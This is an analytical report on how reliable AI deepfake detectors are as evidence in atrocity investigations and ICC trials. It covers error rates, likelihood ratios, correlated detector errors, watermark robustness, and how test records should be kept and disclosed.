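Resizing a picture and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, reduced detection by 19 to 27 percentage points. Messaging apps commonly resize and recompress pictures, so sending fakes through these apps could hide many of them from detectors.

Blur can also lead detectors to flag authentic photographs as fake. Pandey's training material included blurred photographs labelled as real, to teach the detector that a blurred picture isn't necessarily fake. When trained without them, it flagged between 13% and 40% of blurred authentic photographs. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all lead to false flags, and that images from conflict zones often have several of these features.

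When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred or rotated their political images and videos, most detectors' AUC hardly changed. They suggest that social media had already degraded the files, so further processing made little difference. A detector that is already close to guessing also can't get much worse. But a stable AUC doesn't rule out more false alarms, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If compression raised every file's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but more of the authentic files would cross the threshold and be flagged as fake.

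None of these tests isolates the effect of darkness or clip length. Phones often smooth away the speckled noise in night-time pictures, which can make them look blurred, so Pandey's findings are a reason for caution about night footage, but they don't measure how accurate the tools are on it. Lin and colleagues combined the scores from ten frames of each video, and they thought this might have steadied the results. Ten frames from a two-second clip may be nearly identical, so averaging them would help less.

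Chandra and colleagues looked for features of clips that were associated with detector errors. Even after further training on their collection, audio detectors were about 7 percentage points less accurate on languages other than English. Accuracy was 18 points lower on clips with background music, where the rate of missed fakes was 26 points higher, and 35 points lower on silent clips. The video detectors they tested were 17 points less accurate when someone had altered something other than a face, such as an object or the setting. The clips could have differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't prove that each feature caused the errors. Still, a weapon added to a video may be harder to detect than a swapped face.

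There is less evidence on whether the tools' performance varies with the people and places shown. Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin colour for images, but the detectors did so badly overall that a real difference might not have shown up. Lin and colleagues' files mostly concern American politics. None of these studies compares a tool's performance on similar footage from, say, Sudan and Sweden, so a mission in Sudan can't assume that a good average applies to its files.

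### WITNESS's proposal for a fair test

A detector can also get an excellent score on a benchmark without learning anything about fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that leading detectors do little better than guessing on Chameleon, a widely used set of realistic images from the web. Yet Pandey found that software could separate Chameleon's authentic images from its generated ones just by measuring their width. Every authentic image is 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is.

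Test sets also go out of date. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), by Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, describes a collection of more than 50,000 items and explains that most existing benchmarks focused on older kinds of generated images and deepfake videos, and that the few with newer material used only a handful of open-source generators.

In *TRIED* (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), WITNESS also proposes a broader way of judging detectors (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025). The framework covers explainability, fairness, accessibility and relevance to the local context, as well as technical performance. It draws on cases sent to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force and on consultations with journalists, fact-checkers and technologists around the world.

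These criteria raise four practical questions for an investigator in a conflict zone, and a detector with excellent laboratory accuracy could fail on all of them. Can the person using the tool explain its result? Does it work equally well for the languages and faces in the footage? Can a local group afford it and run it on a slow connection? Has anyone tried it on similar files?

TRIED is still a proposal. In 2025, WITNESS urged NIST, the American standards agency, to include frameworks of this kind in its standards for detecting AI-generated content. Until a standards body adopts one, investigators who want a fair test will probably have to run their own.

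### A test an investigating body could run

Suppose a UN mission expects to receive phone videos of night attacks, mostly through WhatsApp and Telegram, and wants to know whether a detector can help sort them. Before testing the detector, the mission should write down what it will use the result for, which groups of files it will compare and how many errors it could tolerate, so that it can't later choose the comparison that makes the detector look best.

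The mission then needs authentic footage from the region. Local partners could use the phones common there to film streets, markets, damaged buildings and conversations, by day and at night, and keep the original files. Because the partners would know who filmed each clip and where, the mission wouldn't need a detector to establish that it is real. The mission can add earlier atrocity footage that investigators have verified by other means, if sharing it with the tool's maker would put nobody at risk. Unpublished clips are better than famous ones, which may have been in the detector's training data. Clips from different places are also more informative than the same number from one street.

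The mission should send every clip through the usual platforms and save the resulting copies. One copy might go through WhatsApp, another through WhatsApp and then Telegram, and a third could be a screen recording. If the detector passes the original but flags the WhatsApp copy, then WhatsApp's processing can make the detector flag a real clip as fake. This effect would be much harder to see if the copies came from different clips than the originals.

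To make the fakes, the mission can give current video generators descriptions of the authentic scenes, much as Tan and colleagues did with photographs. It should also edit some real clips with AI, for instance to add a weapon or change a uniform, because a forger may alter one detail instead of inventing a whole scene. The fakes need to go through the same platforms as the authentic clips and end up with the same range of sizes, lengths and file formats. Otherwise the detector might identify the fakes by their format.

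Next comes the threshold. Pandey set it using authentic photographs only, since the operator of a detector can collect those but can't know which generator a future forger will use. The mission could do the same by setting aside *n* of its authentic files and ranking them from the lowest detector score to the highest. If it can tolerate a false debunk rate of *ε*, the threshold is the score in position *k*, where

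*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number.

With 199 files and a tolerated rate of 5%, *k* is 190. The mission would flag a new file only if its score was higher than the 190th-lowest score among those files. On average, this would wrongly flag no more than 5% of new authentic files, if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the mission set the threshold with clear daytime videos and then received dark ones, that guarantee would no longer hold.

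After choosing the threshold, the mission should keep it fixed and test the detector on the remaining authentic files and the fakes. All copies of a clip must stay in the same group, or the detector will be tested on near-duplicates of files that helped to set its threshold. Some commercial tools give only a verdict, so the mission has to test them at the maker's threshold.

The results should give both kinds of error for each group, with the number of files. Suppose the detector wrongly flags three of 300 authentic daytime clips and 13 of 100 authentic night clips. Its overall false debunk rate is 4%, but its rate for night clips is 13%. A mission investigating night attacks should use the 13% figure. It should also compare error rates by platform, language and type of fake, although the rates for small groups will be very uncertain.

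The mission also needs to count the files for which a tool gives no judgment. Incode, one of the commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested, rejects files in which it finds no face or only a very small one. Its published accuracy therefore leaves out the sort of footage an atrocity investigator might have. If the tool is a chatbot, the mission should ask it about each file several times and report how often the answer changes.

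The results of a test like this apply only to the version of the detector and the kinds of files tested. The mission should repeat the test when the company updates the detector, a new generator becomes popular, or witnesses start sending footage through a different app.

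## Turning error rates into evidential weight

Once an investigating body has measured a detector's two error rates, it can work out how much a flag should count by combining them with the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the files being checked. The archive and detector in the examples below are illustrative.

### Flags in a large archive

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 videos, of which 200 are fake, and a detector flags 80% of fakes and 5% of authentic videos. It flags 160 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 authentic videos. About 75% of the 650 flagged videos are therefore authentic, and an investigator who deleted every flagged video would lose those 490 real recordings.

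The likelihood ratio is the probability of a tool's output if the file is fake, divided by the probability of the same output if the file is authentic. An output with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish fake files from authentic ones. This detector flags 80% of fake files and 5% of authentic ones, so a flag has a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. The ratio for an unflagged file is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the detector is nearly five times as likely to pass an authentic file as a fake one.

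To apply the ratio, multiply it by the odds that the file was fake before anyone ran the tool, known as the prior odds:

odds after the test = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

In this archive, the prior odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag raises them to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%, which matches the count above.

Now suppose all the videos are dark and heavily compressed, and on such footage the detector flags 60% of fakes and 20% of authentic videos. It flags 120 fakes and 1,960 authentic videos, so about 94% of the flagged videos are authentic. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 3.

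Two tools with the same accuracy can have very different likelihood ratios. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of detectors on 2,000 pictures of faces. The combination and its best single member were both right 94.7% of the time, but the combination wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real photographs and the single detector only 0.7%. Their likelihood ratios were therefore about 15 and 129. If 1% of pictures were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's. Both tools' results are probably inflated, because the real and fake pictures had different compression settings, and software could have told them apart from that alone.

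Base rates can be much lower than 2%. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), a detector flagged 0.052% of about 15 million Twitter profile images as AI-generated. Profile pictures are a poor guide to atrocity footage, and the rate also depends on the source. A collection of viral clips will contain a higher share of fakes than one from trusted local partners. Investigators can estimate their own base rate by fully verifying a random sample of files. Counting flags instead can overstate it. In the first example, the detector flags 6.5% of the archive, more than three times the true share of fakes.

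### The error rate and test size an archive would need

Suppose investigators want a flag alone to raise the probability that a video is fake to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 49, they need a likelihood ratio of 19 × 49 = 931. If the detector still catches 80% of fakes, its false debunk rate has to be below 0.80/931, or about 0.09%, which means wrongly flagging fewer than one in every 1,100 authentic videos.

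Showing that a detector is this good takes a large test. If its false debunk rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no false debunks on *n* authentic files is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, investigators need *n* to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, or roughly 3/*p*. For the archive, the detector would have to be tested on about 3,500 authentic files with no false debunks, or about 5,500 with one. Even a detector with half the permitted error rate would have only about a 22% chance of making no false debunks on 3,500 files.

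Published tests are much smaller. The benchmark by Deshmukh and colleagues has 21 authentic images, so a tool that flagged none of them could still have a false debunk rate of up to 13%. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 tools and models on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of claims about public events. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest ratio, about 38. It flagged 60% of the fakes and ten of the genuine photographs, or 1.57%. With only ten false flags, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80. In the illustrative archive, more than half of the files flagged by a tool with a ratio of 38 would still be authentic.

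### A single disputed video

The same detector can be much more useful for a single video in a trial. Suppose that, on the other evidence, the video is equally likely to be fake or authentic. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, and a flag with a ratio of 16 makes the video about 94% likely to be fake. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of only 19. For that, a detector that catches 80% of fakes would need a false debunk rate of about 4.2%, which investigators could demonstrate by testing it on about 70 authentic files with no errors.

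| Share of fakes before the test | Flag, ratio 3 | Flag, ratio 16 | Flag, ratio 931 | No flag, ratio 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 48% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 6% | 25% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 25% | 64% | 99% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% | 17% |

The table gives the probability that a file is fake after the test, and it shows why the prior odds need to rest on evidence. If a government's bare denial moved a video from the 2% row to the 50% row, a flag with a ratio of 16 would make the video 94% likely to be fake instead of 25%, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

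### What the expert should report

An expert who has tested the detector can say that a flag is 16 times more likely if the video is fake than if it is authentic. This doesn't mean that a flagged video is 16 times more likely to be fake than authentic. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, or the transposed conditional. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) illustrates it with a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the detector's flags are correct, but if half are, 95% are correct.

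In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer that Europe's network of forensic institutes produced for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend that experts report the likelihood ratio and leave the judge or jury to decide what happened. They consider this compatible with the free assessment of evidence, which is how ICC judges work.

Dividing the work this way makes practical sense. The judge has heard the witnesses and seen the other recordings, and the examiner may have done neither. If the examiner allowed for a successful geolocation when calculating a probability, and the judge then considered it too, the geolocation would count twice. The examiner can still show, as in the table, what the ratio would imply for a range of prior odds.

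The ratio also depends on which two explanations the expert compares. Suppose the detector flags 80% of wholly generated videos, 5% of untouched ones and 60% of real videos that someone has brightened with AI. If the expert compares a generated video with an untouched one, a flag has a ratio of 80/5, or 16. If the other side says that an activist brightened a real video, the ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, and the flag is very weak evidence that the video was generated. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, asks experts to state the competing explanations. It also warns that an alternative which simply denies the prosecution's account may inflate the ratio.

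The guidance has a verbal scale for these ratios. A ratio between 1 and 3 does not help decide between the explanations. From 3 to 10, the result is "slightly more probable" under one explanation than the other, from 10 to 100 it is "more probable", and from 100 to 1,000 "much more probable". The Regulator thinks a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality data set. On this scale, the detector's flag on clear footage falls near the bottom of the "more probable" range, and its flag on degraded footage barely helps.

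Words alone can overstate a result. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners chose "strong support" for a pair of face images with a calculated likelihood ratio of about 27. On the European scale used in that study, the phrase usually means a ratio of at least 10,000. Courts should receive the ratio and the size of the test behind it along with the words.

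A detector's raw score can carry more information than a yes-or-no flag, but an expert first has to convert it into a likelihood ratio. For a score of about 0.97, the ratio is the share of fakes that score about 0.97 divided by the share of authentic files that do. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that the test files used for this need to resemble the files in the case as closely as possible. That is difficult for atrocity footage. Converting a score also takes more test files than converting a flag, because only a few files will score close to any given value.

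### Different thresholds for the two errors

How sure investigators need to be before acting on a flag depends on the harm each error would do. If wrongly discarding an authentic video is *c* times as bad as keeping a fake, they should discard a video only when the odds that it is fake exceed *c* to 1. If they set *c* at 20 because a discarded video might never get another look, they would need a likelihood ratio above 980 in the illustrative archive.

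Moving a video down the queue does much less harm. If needlessly delaying an authentic video is only a tenth as bad as spending an analyst's time on a fake, odds of 1 to 10 that a video is fake are enough to justify moving it down, and reaching those odds requires a likelihood ratio of 4.9. The detector exceeds that threshold on clear footage, where its ratio is 16, but not on degraded footage, where its ratio is 3.

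For a prosecutor who offers a video as authentic, the error to avoid is instead a missed fake. If the prior odds are even and the detector doesn't flag the video, it still has a 17% chance of being fake. To lower that chance to 1%, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1% of fakes if it still flagged 5% of authentic files. If the video is the only proof of an essential fact, a 17% chance that it is fake would be hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

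An unflagged result is even weaker evidence if the alleged forgery is a small edit. Yu and colleagues tested detection tools on 20 pairs of images, each made up of a real photograph and an AI-edited version of it. For 17 pairs, most of the tools accepted both versions as real. When the dispute is about a detail such as a badge or a weapon, an unflagged result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

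One cut-off cannot serve both purposes. A mission could use a high cut-off for "probably fake" and a low one for "no sign of AI", and treat scores in between as inconclusive. It should then publish the number of inconclusive files with its results.

### When several detectors agree

If one detector's flag has a ratio of 16 and another's has a ratio of 5, they can be multiplied to give a ratio of 80 only if the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one detector on a file doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that experts who wrongly assume independence risk double-counting the evidence.

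Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven text detectors judged 91 essays by people who were not native English speakers. On average, each detector wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have agreed on flagging about three essays at most, but they agreed on 18. Those essays had unusually predictable wording, which several early detectors treated as a sign of AI. Blur or heavy compression could similarly mislead several image detectors at once, so they might agree that a real night-time video is fake.

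Like the four models tested on SLED-1400, image detectors tend to miss the same fakes. Yu and colleagues compared three families of tools: detectors trained on images alone, language models adapted for forensic work, and the models behind general chatbots. For 96 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of the tools in each family labelled the image "real". Choosing models from different companies may help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairs of language models from different families shared fewer errors on average than pairs from the same family, but the two ranges overlapped substantially.

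Two detectors' false alarms can be independent even when their misses are not. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two text detectors on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. But they tended to miss the same AI-written text. The paper left a third detector out of the calculation because it came from the same developer as one of the others, and including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

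A general chatbot may also rely on the same evidence as the judge. Yu and colleagues showed the models whole social media posts and then only the pictures cropped from them. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of the fakes in the full posts but 34% in the cropped pictures, partly because cropping removed captions and visible watermarks. If a model flags a picture because of an implausible caption, and the judge has the same doubt about the caption, the model's verdict adds no new evidence.

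Systems that combine several detectors can fail in ways that a list of error rates doesn't show. Singh and colleagues tested their combined system on an image of a single pixel. Four of its five scores came back empty, and the remaining detector rated the image as almost certainly real, yet the system put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 99.85%. Three of the empty scores came from versions of one detector that prepare images in the same way, so they failed together. The researchers recommend that a system give no verdict unless at least two differently designed detectors have returned a score.

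### Corroboration between AI models

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (July 2026) proposed treating an image as fake only if two or more models classify it as fake. Abductive reasoning means looking for the most likely explanation of several pieces of evidence taken together. The aim is to reduce the number of real images wrongly labeled fake by more than it reduces the number of fakes caught.

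Ali ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs from Flickr. The ratios below follow from the published counts.

| Rule for calling an image fake | Fakes caught | Authentic photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 85.0% | 16.8% | About 5 |
| Detector B alone | 79.1% | 5.5% | About 14 |
| Any two of the three agree | 69.5% | 1.7% | About 42 |
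| All three agree | 6.5% | None of 2,000 | At least about 35 |

As Ali hoped, requiring two detectors to agree reduced false debunks by 70% compared with detector B alone, and it caught only 12% fewer fakes. But the detectors' errors were not independent. At least two detectors wrongly flagged each of 33 photographs, when independent errors would have produced about 19 such cases. Multiplying the ratios of A and B would therefore give about 73, well above the 42 that Ali's data support. Even with a ratio of 42, more than half of the flagged videos in the illustrative archive would be authentic.

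When all three detectors had to agree, they produced no false debunks in 2,000 photographs. Ali calculates, using a slightly stricter convention than the one above, that this result is compatible with a false debunk rate of up to 0.18%. Because they agreed on so few fakes, the test can't show that their agreement has a likelihood ratio above about 35.

Ali acknowledges not testing whether one detector with a stricter threshold would do just as well. There is some reason to think it might. On a subset of 400 images, Hive alone caught 84% of the fakes and flagged no authentic photographs. A rule requiring any two of five tools to agree caught 91.5% but wrongly flagged four photographs. Singh and colleagues' combination of detectors outperformed its best single detector only after they refitted it on images from the same collection as the test. Ali's authentic photographs were also at least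 12 years old and came from a different website than the fakes, so the detectors may have responded partly to differences in age or compression.

One of the five tools, OpenAI's SynthID reader, looks for watermarks, so it should fail for different reasons than the detectors. It found a mark in 36 of 200 fakes and in none of 200 photographs. The marks appeared only in images posted on or after 25 April 2026, four days after GPT-Image-2 was released. Over the whole sample, finding no mark had a likelihood ratio of 0.82, which is very weak evidence that an image is authentic.

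Ali compares the proposal to Scotland's corroboration rule. According to the Scottish Government's *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, the rule required at least two independent sources to establish that a crime was committed and that the accused committed it. Ali quotes a 2018 textbook that applies the rule to each "crucial" fact, but Scottish judges have since relaxed it. *Statement on the Lord Advocate's Reference to the Court of Appeal*, from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS), explains that after a 2023 ruling only the case against the accused needs corroboration, not each separate element.

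Scottish judges have also had to decide what counts as a second source. In 2024 they accepted by a majority that a statement a complainer (the alleged victim) made soon after an attack could corroborate the complainer's own account. The Independent reports that Lady Paton had concerns about using such statements to identify the attacker, and called evidence from other sources "a salutary safeguard". Two detectors trained on similar pictures raise much the same concern. A hash-matched original from the person who filmed, or a second recording from another position, would be better corroboration because it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a detector.

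The comparison with Scotland has a more serious weakness in a criminal trial. Scotland's rule protects the accused by making a conviction harder, whereas Ali's rule makes it harder to call an image fake, which helps the side that needs the image to be authentic. At the ICC, that is often the prosecutor. A defendant needs only a reasonable doubt about guilt, not proof that a video is fake, and a single well-tested detector might contribute to that doubt. The two-model rule is better suited to sorting an archive, where it would mainly stop investigators from discarding real videos.

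## Recording and disclosing the test

A likelihood ratio is useful to a court only if someone other than the first examiner can check the test result it is based on. The examiner therefore has to keep a record that lets a second person repeat the test, and the party relying on the result has to show that record to the other side.

### What a second examiner needs

Forensic laboratories already keep records of this kind. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Singh and Devi (2026) note in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that the UK Forensic Science Regulator's code also requires laboratories to validate their methods and keep technical records that a competent practitioner could work from.

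For an AI authenticity judgment, the record should include:

- the hash of the file, computed just before the test
- the file's processing history, including where this copy came from and every conversion, crop or trim
- the tool's name, maker and exact model version
- the date and time of the test
- the settings or, for a chatbot, the full wording of the prompt and of any earlier messages in the same chat
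- the threshold, with proof that the examiner fixed it before the test
- the raw output, such as the score itself, as well as the label
- every repeat run, including runs that failed or gave a different answer
- the validation report, with both error rates for similar files
- the examiner's name and training, and what the examiner already knew about the case.

The errors in Gemini's SynthID checks show why the prompt and the earlier messages belong on the list. Google could not repeat The Intercept's test exactly without the wording of the question. Gemini also had a fault that made it repeat its previous result, and a record of only the second file and its answer would have hidden that fault.

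An examiner who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can choose the verdict. If a detector gives a video 0.72, the video counts as "fake" at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.75. The examiner can write down the threshold in a short test plan and send the plan's hash to the other party before opening the video, so any later change to the plan would show.

A test that gives the same result every time can still be wrong. A detector that mistakes the blur in a night video for a sign of AI may return the same score on a hundred runs. Repeat runs show whether the tool is stable, but only the validation report shows how often it is right. An examiner shouldn't count ten identical runs as ten pieces of evidence.

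### Tools that run on a company's servers

Many commercial detectors and all the big chatbots run on their makers' computers, and the makers can change these tools without telling users. Suppose a prosecutor's examiner uploads a video in March 2026 and gets a score of 0.35, well below the threshold. In 2028 a defence expert uploads the same video to the same website and gets 0.91. Matching hashes show that the file is unchanged, so either the company altered the model or the software that prepares files for it, or the tool's scores vary from run to run. If the company no longer has the old version, nobody can find out whether the first result was an error or the new version introduced one.

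An investigating body can reduce this risk by asking the maker to keep a numbered version available, or at least to state the version with every result. It can also keep perhaps 50 non-sensitive reference files and run them through the tool immediately before the disputed video. If a defence expert later runs the same files and gets the same scores, the tool probably hasn't changed in any way that matters. If the scores differ, the court knows it can no longer repeat the original test.

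The most reliable solution is a tool that investigators can run on their own computers. They can store the model, its settings and the surrounding software together and give the defence an identical copy. They may lose little accuracy by doing this, since one retuned open-source image detector was almost as accurate as the best commercial one.

Running the tool locally also protects the people in the footage. An upload may give a company a witness's face and voice, the coordinates stored in the file, and the account and internet address of the investigator who sent it. An employee might look at the video, a hacker might steal it, or a court in the company's country might order the company to hand it over. Even a company that deletes files promptly may keep a log of which human rights group tested which video and when. If the video is not yet public, a government could learn from the log that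 someone has been filming its soldiers.

Investigators who remove metadata or blur faces before uploading create a new file with a different hash, and the edits may affect the tool's score. They need to record both hashes and test whether the same edits change the tool's results on harmless videos. If the recording is already public, they can upload the public copy, although its extra compression may make the result less reliable.

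### The study of watermark evidence

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (July 2026) tried to turn requirements like these into a score. They assessed text watermarks against digital forensics guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and the *Daubert* factors, which US federal judges use to assess scientific evidence. Judges consider whether the method can be tested and has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

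The researchers drew up 12 criteria, each worth up to five points:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Technical | Repeatability, robustness, detectability, quantifiability |
| Legal | Reliability, peer review, known error rate, testability |
| Operational | Accessibility, efficiency, documentation, independence |

A method counts as conditionally ready for forensic use if it scores at least 40 of the 60 points and passes three compulsory tests. Both error rates must be documented and open to independent calculation. Results must be repeatable across sessions. Tampering with a text must not raise its detection score in 20% or more of cases, since damage to a watermark should make it harder to find.

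Tamim and Khan tested three ways of watermarking text. The simplest to explain is KGW, which uses the previous token (a word or part of a word) to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The generator then favours green tokens. To find the watermark, a detector counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

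where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The study's detector reported a watermark when *z* reached 4. The second method, Unigram, uses one fixed green list, and the third was an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text.

For each method, the researchers generated 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens from 15 prompts. A small language model then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. The researchers kept the 846 paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning but differed enough in wording.

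| Method | Watermarks found before paraphrasing | Detected watermarks lost after paraphrasing | Unmarked texts flagged | Score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 runs | 0 of 237 | 37 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 runs | 0 of 237 | 40 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 runs | 10 of 184 | 35 |

All three methods passed the compulsory tests, but the researchers judged that each fully satisfied only two of the five *Daubert* factors. Moving the SynthID-Text detector's threshold by 10% in either direction changed 93.6% of its verdicts.

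The study is good evidence that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, but its percentages need careful interpretation. The 100 runs for KGW came from nine texts, the only ones in which the detector had found a watermark, and the 41 for Unigram came from five. The texts were also short, at 50 tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach a *z* of 4, while a 200-token text needs 129 (about 65%). In an earlier study that Tamim and Khan cite, SynthID-Text's detector found 99.8% of watermarks in unaltered text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. The short texts are therefore probably a major reason for the low detection rates before paraphrasing. Tamim and Khan describe the ten flagged controls as human writing, but a language model had paraphrased those too.

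The most useful result for courts is that Unigram reached the pass mark of 40 even though its detector missed 83% of watermarked texts and found none after paraphrasing. Good marks for documentation and peer review made up for its poor detection. A court should therefore ask for the error rates and give little weight to a total score or a certificate.

The study did not test pictures or video, so its percentages do not apply to them. A text watermark is a pattern of word choices, so rewording the text destroys it. An image watermark is in the pixels, and the one on the fake McConnell picture survived being shared as screenshots. A fair test of image watermarks would have to include the nearest equivalent to paraphrasing, which is having a second image model redraw the picture.

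The researchers' questions do apply to images. An expert who relies on an image watermark should be able to give both error rates for files that have been through the same apps, and show that the result is repeatable. Tamim and Khan's record is a good model. They hashed their files at every stage, archived every run and repeated each experiment with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), which produced identical files. They rightly treated the second run as proof of repeatability, not as additional data.

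### What an ICC prosecutor has to disclose

At the ICC, disclosure rules determine how much of the record the defence will see. Under Article 67(2) of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must disclose, "as soon as practicable", evidence that he or she believes shows or tends to show the accused's innocence, reduces the accused's guilt, or may affect the credibility of prosecution evidence. The duty covers anything in the prosecutor's possession or control. If it is unclear whether an item qualifies, the judges decide.

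Rule 77 of the International Criminal Court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* also lets the defence inspect documents, photographs and other objects that the prosecutor holds if the prosecutor intends to use them as evidence, if they came from the accused, or if they are "material to the preparation of the defence". In *Appeal of Dyilo* (2008), the court's appeals judges read that last phrase broadly, as covering all objects relevant to preparing the defence. A detector's validation report should qualify even if it makes the detector look good, because the defence needs it to decide whether to challenge the result.

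Rule 81(1) protects a party's internal reports and memoranda, and a prosecutor might argue that this covers a detector result in an analyst's notes. The argument is reasonable for the analyst's opinions about trial strategy but weak for the score, which is the result of a test on a piece of evidence. The Rome Statute also prevails over the Rules if the two conflict, so Rule 81(1) can't override the duty in Article 67(2). The prosecutor could withhold the notes and disclose the test record separately.

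The defence has a much narrower duty to disclose. Under Rule 78, the prosecutor may inspect only what the defence intends to use as evidence. A defence team could therefore run ten detectors on an authentic video and submit only the result from the one that classified it as fake. Judges can order further disclosure. When either side submits a single result, they should ask how many tools that side ran.

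### An example with three detectors

Suppose a prosecutor has a night-time video of soldiers shooting prisoners and wants to use it against the soldiers' commander. An examiner runs three detectors on it. Detectors A and B do not flag the video as fake, but detector C does. The prosecutor believes C is wrong and wants to cite only A and B.

Article 67(2) requires the prosecutor to disclose C's result as well, because it may affect the credibility of the video. Judges at the International Criminal Court have rejected the kind of reasoning a prosecutor might use to withhold it, such as that A and B both gave a different result or that C is known to perform badly at night. They did so in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting and using child soldiers. The court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008) quotes an earlier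 majority ruling that it is irrelevant whether other evidence undermines the exculpatory item. The judges also doubted that disclosing similar evidence could ever make up for withholding a particular item, since the accused has a right to both. If an item is potentially exculpatory, only the judges can allow the prosecutor to withhold it, and they must see the original in full.

Omitting C's result can make a large difference. Assume that each detector flags 80% of fakes and 5% of authentic videos, that their errors are independent, and that the other evidence leaves the video equally likely to be fake or authentic. An unflagged result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, as in the illustrative archive. Based on the results from A and B alone, the odds that the video is fake are 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.044, which is a probability of 4%. C's flag multiplies those odds by 16 and raises the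 probability to about 41%. Detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real figures would differ, but a judge who heard only about A and B would think the case for authenticity much stronger than it is.

The prosecutor could disclose C's result and still have a good answer to it. On the same assumptions, exactly one of the three detectors would flag an authentic video 13.5% of the time and a fake 9.6% of the time, so a single flag is slightly more common for authentic videos. The prosecutor can explain this, present C's error rate for night footage, and return to the witnesses and the geolocation. If the defence discovered the hidden result halfway through the trial, the prosecutor would have to make the same argument to judges who now had less reason to trust the rest of the evidence.

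The number of tools also matters. With the same error rates, two detectors would both pass a fake 4% of the time. If an examiner ran ten, at least two would pass a fake 62% of the time, and the examiner could report only those. The record therefore has to list every tool the examiner ran, including those that gave no result.

Article 67(2) does not cover results that the prosecutor never had. If a human rights group ran all three detectors but handed over only the results from A and B, the prosecutor would not have C's result and might not know about it. Prosecutors should ask anyone who supplies a recording for a signed list of every test they know was run on it.

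Recording and disclosing scores is harder when a detector is used to sort an archive, because it may produce a score for each of several million files. The International Nuremberg Principles Academy reports that the experts it consulted found ICC disclosure burdensome even before digital evidence came into use, and that searchable electronic disclosure systems have reduced the burden. If the software saves each score next to the file's hash, the prosecutor can disclose the relevant scores without copying them by hand.

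### Confidential sources

Article 54(3)(e) lets the prosecutor accept documents or information on condition of confidentiality, solely to generate new evidence. A UN mission might confidentially supply a video so that investigators can look for the person who filmed it. Under Rule 82, the prosecutor can't introduce that video as evidence without the mission's consent and adequate prior disclosure to the accused. Even if the mission consents, the judges can't summon its staff to explain where the video came from. A party relying on a detector result may therefore be unable to provide the video's processing history.

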